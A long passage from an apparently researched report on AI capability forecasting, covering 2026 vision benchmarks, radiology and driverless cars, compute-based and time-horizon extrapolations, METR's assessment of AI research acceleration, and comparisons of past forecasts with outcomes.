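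Chen and colleagues suspect that the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description, which cannot capture the exact path of a curve. If so, drawing the answer might be easier than stating it. They tested this with image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best one solved 18.3% of 280 questions, and none traced a single maze correctly. The experiment used different models and different scoring, so it can't settle whether verbal description is the only obstacle, but it gives little reason to think so.

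By September 2026 the best model had caught up with people in some visual abilities but remained well behind in others. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision and BlindTest, and combined the results for each ability. Each benchmark's developers provided the human scores below.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
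|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial relations in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Visual logic problems | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what is in a picture | 77.0 | 98.9 |

Astra is furthest behind people at recognition, which machines had supposedly mastered first, and furthest ahead in mathematics. This is nearly the reverse of what the experts expected in 2016. But the size of the recognition gap depends on which questions are asked. Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which current models still do poorly, and they would have found hardly any gap if they had used snapshots of cats and bridges.

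Astra also does worse at measuring things than at naming them. Its error in reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from several photographs was about 2.3 times that of a specialised program. But it outperformed the specialised programs it was compared with at finding and outlining objects in ordinary pictures, a task that used to require such programs.

The choice of questions matters even more in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from November. It has 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question went in only after three people had answered it correctly. Astra again came first, but with only 65.6%, even though a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

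Rasheed and colleagues had measured Astra's counting at 82.7% only two months earlier. One reason for the difference is that Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. If a model answered 950 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly, and the designers then removed nine in ten of the questions it got right, 95 right answers and 50 wrong ones would remain. The model would score about 66%, although it would still be right on 95% of everyday questions. Su and colleagues have shown that there are many questions that people find easy and models don't, but not how often a user would run into one.

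In October 2026, Scale AI and its partner Elorian published another test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, which asks about photographs and videos. The Russian article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports that people averaged 93.1% and Astra 53.6%. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, a tie with Astra given the margin of error. Some questions are plainly about perception, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. Others, such as who in a room has unspoken authority, need the broad kind of perception that Chalmers and colleagues thought inseparable from the rest of cognition.

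Scale's researchers examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to missed visual cues and about 5% to faulty logic. More reasoning before answering did not help on average, unlike in the ARC-AGI games. But the 94% may include some failures of understanding, because a model that fails to recognize which cue matters will also appear to have missed it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* argues more broadly that tests such as BlindTest and BabyVision compare models with people without isolating the ability that models lack. It suggests that this ability is active vision, which means choosing where to look next. Some evidence on counting fits this idea. Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra counted better with tools that let it point to each object before adding them up. But in Scale's test, cropping the pictures to imitate a person's focus made hardly any difference.

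### One error in a thousand

A program that mislabels one picture in a thousand is good enough for a photo library, and image recognition was ready for that use by the mid-2010s. The same error rate is far too high for a machine making many decisions that nobody checks.

A system that is 99.9% accurate per decision and makes 1,000 decisions a day makes one error a day on average. If the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting through a day without an error and less than a 0.1% chance of getting through a week. To average only one error a year, it would have to cut its error rate by a factor of 365 and be right about 99.9997% of the time.

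A benchmark of 1,000 questions can hardly distinguish these two systems. The better one will almost certainly get full marks, but the worse one also has a 37% chance of doing so. Developers can therefore reach the top of a benchmark with most of the work on reliability still to do, and they can no longer use the benchmark to guide that work.

The remaining errors are also the hardest to remove, because they tend to come from unusual cases. Suppose 990 of the day's 1,000 decisions are routine and the system gets 99.99% of them right, while the other ten are unusual and it gets 90% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 99.89%. It makes about one error a day on the unusual decisions and one every ten days on the routine ones, so perfecting the routine decisions would remove only 9% of its errors. To make one error a year, it would have to get every routine decision right and 99.97% of the unusual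 ones, and it has the fewest examples of those to learn from.

Some errors can be corrected before they do harm. A car that misjudges a distance can look again a moment later, and a person can check a doubtful scan. How long a system takes to get from good average accuracy to useful work therefore depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. Reasoning tests also measure average accuracy, so a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 does not show how well a model would handle the rare problems in a job.

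### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

That alone doesn't prove that programs read scans badly. Hinton was talking about interpreting images, but radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, compare the result with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and take responsibility for the report. A program could outperform radiologists at interpreting images without being able to replace them.

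Average accuracy is especially misleading in medicine, where the cases that matter most are often rare. If five of every 1,000 screening scans show cancer, a program that labels every scan healthy is 99.5% accurate but finds no cancers. Researchers therefore have to report separately how many cancers a program finds and how many healthy people it flags for further tests.

Recent results for general models are very uneven. On exam-style questions about medical images, Rasheed and colleagues report 86.0% for Astra and 45.5% for people, though the questions cover more specialties than any one doctor practises. Astra did much worse when it had to point to the evidence. It scored 61.5 at marking the area of a chest X-ray that a phrase describes, against 81.8 for RadVLM, a program made for chest X-rays. But at locating structures in three-dimensional scans such as abdominal CT, Astra beat an older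 specialised program by 73.9 to 59.4.

Astra's worst medical result was on microscope images of tissue, the kind pathologists examine. It could often find cell nuclei but had trouble telling their types apart. It scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialised program and 82.0 for people. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that a model may have a lot of medical knowledge and reason well about an image but lack the perceptual skill to see small differences in it.

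They also had Astra direct an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but four pins had become five, pins had appeared on an empty lane, and the lettering on a banner had changed. A program that made such errors when cleaning up a medical scan could add or remove a sign of disease.

None of these tests compared a model with radiologists reading a normal day's scans, so they cannot settle whether Hinton was right about accuracy. They show that in 2026 a leading general model still read chest X-rays less precisely than a program built for the job. General models can answer questions about radiology images but do not yet read them dependably.

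### Driving

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020.

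The service then grew slowly for several years and very quickly in 2026. At the start of that year, Waymo carried passengers in five places: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin (Geo News, *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*). In February it was serving ten metropolitan areas and said it had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). In September it reached 14 cities with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

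Waymo usually starts with invited riders in a new city. By 14 October anyone could hail one of its rides in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The company has more than 4,000 vehicles and plans to open in London and Munich, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Tesla also offers driverless rides in several American cities, including Austin, Dallas and Miami.

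Waymo's self-driving cars are a success for machine perception, but they fall short of Chollet's example of broad generalisation, a car that can drive itself anywhere. Waymo expands one city at a time, which limits the number of unfamiliar situations its cars meet.

Rare events explain much of the delay. Ordinary traffic provides millions of examples of cars stopping at red lights, but very few of a worker carrying a stop sign down the road, the case that Marcus's Tesla got wrong. There are a great many kinds of these events, though each one is unlikely.

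Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. It then meets a rare event about every 10,000 miles, which is about a year's driving for many people. After a million miles, a test fleet has met about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. After 10 million miles it has met about 630, and after 30 million about 950. The fleet needs roughly another 40 million miles to meet nearly all of the last 50, and one encounter may not be enough to learn from. Engineers can reduce the miles needed by simulating events, but only those they think of.

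Perception is only part of the difficulty of automated driving. A car that correctly identifies a cyclist must still predict whether the cyclist will turn and choose a safe response. The years between the early promises and the services of 2026 therefore reflect more than the time needed to make perception reliable.

Developers also need time to show that a car is safe. Road crashes in the United States kill slightly more than one person per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with a true rate of one death per 100 million miles would have about a 14% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death, and that chance would fall to 5% only at about 300 million miles. Each major change to the software also makes the earlier miles less informative. Less serious crashes are much more frequent, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the early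 safety records of autonomous vehicles as promising and treats the vehicles as an exception among robots, most of which still struggle outside controlled settings.

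## Extrapolations from computing power and measured trends

Many forecast dates, like Brin's for driverless cars, are judgements, but some forecasters calculate theirs. They choose a quantity they can measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI completes, decide how much of it a machine needs, and work out when the trend will reach that level. The assumptions are harder to check than the arithmetic, and they can change the date by decades.

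### From the retina to the brain

Ten years after *Mind Children*, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated when affordable computers would be as powerful as a brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had already programmed robots to do similar work. The calculation has three steps:

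1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec compared his estimate of the whole brain's computing power with Deep Blue, which examined chess moves as fast as a general computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is a thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured the fraction, though, so a Deep Blue ten times slower might have seemed to fit his estimate just as well.

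Moravec estimated the date by asking when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, the price at which he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense. The best supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million for 3 million MIPS, $1,000 bought about 150 MIPS, so computing had to become nearly 700,000 times cheaper. That requires computing power per dollar to double about 19 times. The date would be 2017 if it doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s, and 2037 if it doubled every two years, as was typical in the decades after the war. Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

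The third step is the least secure, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would lower the requirement a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls scaling by neurons in the mid-1980s and getting a tenth of his later figure. But a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year. Exponential growth makes such forecasts insensitive to errors in the target and very sensitive to the doubling time.

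An estimate of when computers will be powerful enough predicts when machines will reason only if hardware is the obstacle. Moravec argued that AI had generally improved as fast as researchers got better computers. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant that the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. Moravec's case was better for perception, where he had a measurement of the retina, than for reasoning, where he had only the comparison with chess. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that the idea that computers were already fast enough and lacked only the right program could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

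### How long a learner waits for feedback

Moravec estimated that running a finished mind would take 100 million MIPS. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on much larger computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, but he did not account for this training when he estimated the date. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central quantity was the computing power needed to train such a system. The method is called "biological anchors" because several of its figures come from brains and evolution.

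The core of her method is a product of three numbers:

Training computation = C × T × N

- C is the number of operations the system performs for each second of experience. Cotra estimated it from the brain.
- T is how many seconds of experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well.
- N is the number of such trials it needs. Larger networks need more.

T is about a second for labelling a photograph. For running a company it could be months, because a good decision and a bad one may look alike until then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10¹⁵ and N is 10¹³. Training then takes 10²⁸ operations if feedback comes after a second, about 10³³ if after a day, and about 3 × 10³⁵ if after a year. Suppose also that developers can first afford the one-second version in 2030, and that the computation they can afford, allowing for better algorithms, grows tenfold every three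 years. They will be able to afford the one-day version in about 2045 and the one-year version in about 2052. Two forecasters who agree about the brain, the price of chips and the pace of research can therefore differ by more than 20 years if one assumes that T is a second and the other that it is a year.

Cotra spread her probability across short, medium and long feedback rather than choosing a single value of T, and gave some to other estimates based on a human lifetime and on the whole of evolution. Together these put her 50% date at about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because training on tasks with short feedback looked more promising by then.

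Her formula explains why someone might expect perception decades before reasoning. But it implies a long delay only for reasoning whose quality takes a long time to judge, and only if skills learned on quick tasks do not carry over to it. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, for example. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, and it may learn to plan an essay from that alone.

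### Counting doublings

METR measures what AI systems can do and extends the trend, rather than estimating how much computing power a brain needs. People with the right skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people take. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A system with a 16-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in far less than 16 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 to keep up with better models.

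If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time to any target is:

Time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

In the spring of 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it from 16 hours would take about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven, so a system would reach a work-year in the summer of 2028 or the spring of 2030.

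Both doubling times come from METR's data. Seven months fits the whole period from 2019 to 2025, while four months is closer to the pace since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes of pace are real by fitting different curves to earlier results and checking which best predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. If reasoning was a one-time improvement, the faster pace may not last, and the doubling time may return to closer to seven months.

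The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the position of the curve depends on the few longest ones, and a handful of lucky or unlucky results can shift it a lot. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks, but it had to estimate how long people would need for them.

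### A lower starting point

The 16-hour figure applies to one kind of work and one standard of success. In 2025 METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use, in which a system operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, were dozens of times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they grew at a similar pace. Horizons for driving grew more slowly.

The rule converts a lower starting point directly into a delay. The second row below uses the four-hour horizon at 80% success that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Claude Mythos Preview. The third row assumes a field where the horizon is one-fiftieth of 16 hours.

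| Current horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours, 80% success | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 19 minutes, 50% success | 12.6 | 50 months | 88 months |

A field whose time horizon is 50 times shorter lags by only about two to three years if it improves at the same rate. A slower trend causes a much longer delay. If the horizon in some field doubled only every 20 months, even the seven doublings from 16 hours would take almost 12 years. The fields that lag are the ones in which a machine has to see and act, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Estimates of when AGI will arrive that rely only on the software trend leave these fields out.

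The rule also doesn't establish which horizon is enough, and a work-year is only a round number. It may be too short, since an employee who has spent ten years in a job knows things that no one-year project would require. But a system that can plan for a year may also be able to plan for ten without further improvement. In that case, the horizon would at some point rise sharply, and the steady doubling would badly underestimate progress.

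### A forecast that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has turned these trends into a detailed model. Some of its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The model's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By January 2026, the group's dates for a 50% chance of reaching this milestone were well after 2027, but they have since moved back towards that year.

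| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the April change came after METR revised its measurements and new models kept up the fast trend. The forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. By the simple rule, this shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

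In August the group tried to depend less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift required for an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

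The estimate of current uplift is uncertain. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. The same calculation gives spring 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and autumn 2027 with 4. People also tend to report speed rather than usefulness. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

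The single dates in the table don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027, and another 10 percent that it would arrive after October 2070. All these dates are also conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the pooled 50% date was 2042 for a standard that also includes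 manual work.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to the use of AI in research.

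The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

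Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. A slow earlier period could account for much of the measured acceleration. For example, if an index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points in the latest year, the pace would have increased by a factor of 1.9. If the normal pace had really been 14 points a year, the factor would be less than 1.4.

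Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say by how much. Public models do not settle the matter either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that they could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and no other change of pace, a reading that only the unreleased models make untenable.

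Some economists doubt the explanation for the acceleration more than the measurement of it. Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Both could be partly right, since companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

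If METR is right, it also weakens the assumption behind Moravec's forecast, that AI improves as fast as computers do.

### From double speed to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why she thinks a doubling is close to a forecast of superhuman researchers within a year, although the doubling sounds modest by comparison. Cotra now works at METR, but she took no part in the investigation and did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

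Cotra reasons that researchers supply only part of the progress. Suppose capabilities grow by two units a year, one from larger training runs and one from better methods. To double the total to four while training runs grow as before, researchers must get three units from better methods instead of one. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times as much.

Better methods in turn come from labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that progress rises with the square root of each, so with the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which keeps raising the labour needed, and she arrives at about ten times the labour. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported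 being about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and individual productivity gains are not the same as the whole company's gain.

If labour is already worth ten times as much and each better model adds to it, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. It depends heavily on the square-root assumption, under which progress has no upper limit and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress, however scarce computing power is. But if AI can't shorten the experiments, the time they take limits progress. The square-root assumption is more accurate if a researcher who thinks faster needs fewer experiments, and the time limit matters more if testing each idea requires the same long training run. METR saw no major bottleneck that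 would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

The AI Futures group's extrapolations give slightly later dates. If Anthropic's recent pace continues until AI has the necessary research taste, a superhuman researcher would arrive between July and September 2027. Extending the company's figures on how much of its research AI automates gives late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Much of the data behind these dates comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

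The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures. The forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, their reading of METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by then, so the date rests on a small and unusual part of the model's range. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. The forecasters say that their model was wrong and that they do not yet know why.

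### What happens on real research tasks

Naam mainly objects that these forecasts start from benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI completes tasks that their own staff give it. From these, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting capability-index scores into time horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

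At one doubling every four months, going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours would take about 13 doublings, or 52 months, which would move the date to early 2031. Naam thinks even that is too soon, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

Part of the gap comes from timing people with different familiarity with the task. METR times skilled people who are new to it, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the code and may need a tenth of the time. But that tenfold difference would not fully explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

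The same company's figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task that they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in those seven months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but not slow. The researchers may have started giving the agents different work, so neither interpretation is certain. Together, the figures suggest that AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming dependable on short ones.

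### Software trends and abstract reasoning

None of these trends measures abstract reasoning directly. A time horizon measures the length of a task, not how unfamiliar it is. Moving a large program from one programming language to another may take a person weeks but require few new ideas, whereas an ARC puzzle takes minutes but requires finding a new rule. A system could get much better at moving programs without getting better at ARC puzzles. But ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply in the same months of 2026 that software agents improved quickly, so the two improvements may well have a common cause.

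That cause could be reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Progress has been slower where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, as Cotra's formula would suggest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

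Designing a good test is a fair example of the research taste that a superhuman AI researcher would need. Someone who predicts such a researcher for 2027 is therefore using trends in work that is easier to check to predict broad abstract reasoning, at least within one science. The prediction may still be right, because skill at checkable work might carry over, or because faster engineering might let human researchers find what is missing, much as Christiano expects automated researchers to do. But METR's staff found no useful designs, so forecasters have no measured progress in test design from which to calculate a doubling time.

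## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Many older forecasts can now be checked, though those for 2027 cannot. Machines mastered a leading mathematics contest about 25 years sooner than AI researchers predicted in 2016. The researchers' forecasts about perception were much more accurate. In the 1950s and 1960s, the founders of the field were too optimistic, expecting machines to reason within a decade or two.

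### Eight tasks from the 2016 survey

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged which of the tasks machines had done by February 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander made his own judgments at about the same time in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

The first four tasks below mostly involve perception and the last four mostly involve reasoning. The dates are pooled forecasts from Grace and colleagues, except the first, which is the median answer in Levermore's list.

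| Task | 50% date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object into classes | about 2021 | Success in 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | about 2024 | Success in 2022, but disputed |
| Model a scene in 3D from a short video | about 2028 | Success in 2021, but disputed |
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | about 2025 | No success by early 2023, hard to judge since |
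| Write a simple sorting program from examples | about 2024 | Success in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | about 2050 | Success by late 2025 |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | about 2028 | No success by early 2023, partial success since |
| Routinely produce theorems for top journals | about 2059 | Disputed in 2026 |

The disputes over speech and 3D scenes are partly about which standard to apply. Levermore counts both as successes. Alexander gives dates for both in one table but marks them as unachieved in the next. In the survey, the speech task was to transcribe speech as well as a typical person, so a grader has to decide how much noise and which accents that covers.

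As models have improved, it has become harder to judge whether they can recognise an object from a single picture. The survey's example was a platypus, but the training data for today's models contains thousands of platypus pictures. A fair test would need an object that appears nowhere on the internet.

The sorting program has a similar problem. In the survey's task, a machine must write the program from a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists partway through quicksort, a standard sorting method. Language models can do this, but they have also read many copies of quicksort, so their success is weak evidence that they can work out a method from examples. The survey also asked about playing any unfamiliar computer game, including difficult ones. The best models now play the games of ARC-AGI-3 well, but those are simple grid games.

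The reasoning forecasts had more room for error because they were longer. An event expected in eight years cannot happen 25 years early. It is fairer to compare the actual wait with the expected one. Speech transcription took about 80% of the expected time, if Levermore is right to count it, while modelling a scene took a little over 40% and the Putnam took 28%. The error on mathematics is still the largest by this measure, but the researchers also badly misjudged one perception task, modelling a scene.

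### Right about the total, poor on the details

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' 2016 forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers had expected machines to achieve about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and Levermore counts ten successes.

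Levermore calls this a fairly good performance, but most of it comes from the researchers' forecast of the total number of successes. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22. When Levermore shuffled the researchers' forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about the order in which the tasks would be achieved. But he shuffled them only once, and shuffling also worsens the score by assigning confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, which a cautious guesser would avoid. He found that text and programming had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

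AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. The program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but respondents predicted that AI would not succeed at poker until 2027. According to Alexander, ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

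Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten years away and the hardest-sounding about 50 years away. In the six years between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, because the medium-sounding tasks happened to be five to ten years away at the time.

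### School and university mathematics

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used the forecasting platform Hypermind to pay for forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. Two tested knowledge and reasoning. MATH contains contest problems that require a written answer, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested perception: recognising small images altered to fool the program, and naming the action in a short video.

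The best model then scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for three years later. On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57% for June 2022, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results fell far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely.

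The same people did better on the two perception benchmarks, where the results were somewhat surprising but within the range they had allowed for. The altered-images benchmark was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than they had predicted. These results are evidence that forecasters have misjudged reasoning more than perception. They are more direct evidence than the 2016 survey because the people, the method and the length of the forecast were the same, but they cover only four benchmarks. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt admits that he and the experts he had talked to had also expected slower progress.

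The next test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require original proofs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

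Months later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student scored 90. Those problems had been public for nearly a year, so the model's training data might have included solutions. The start-up Axiom then ran its program on the new problems from the December 2025 contest and reported computer-checkable proofs of all 12, although the program finished some of them after the students' time limit.

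### FrontierMath

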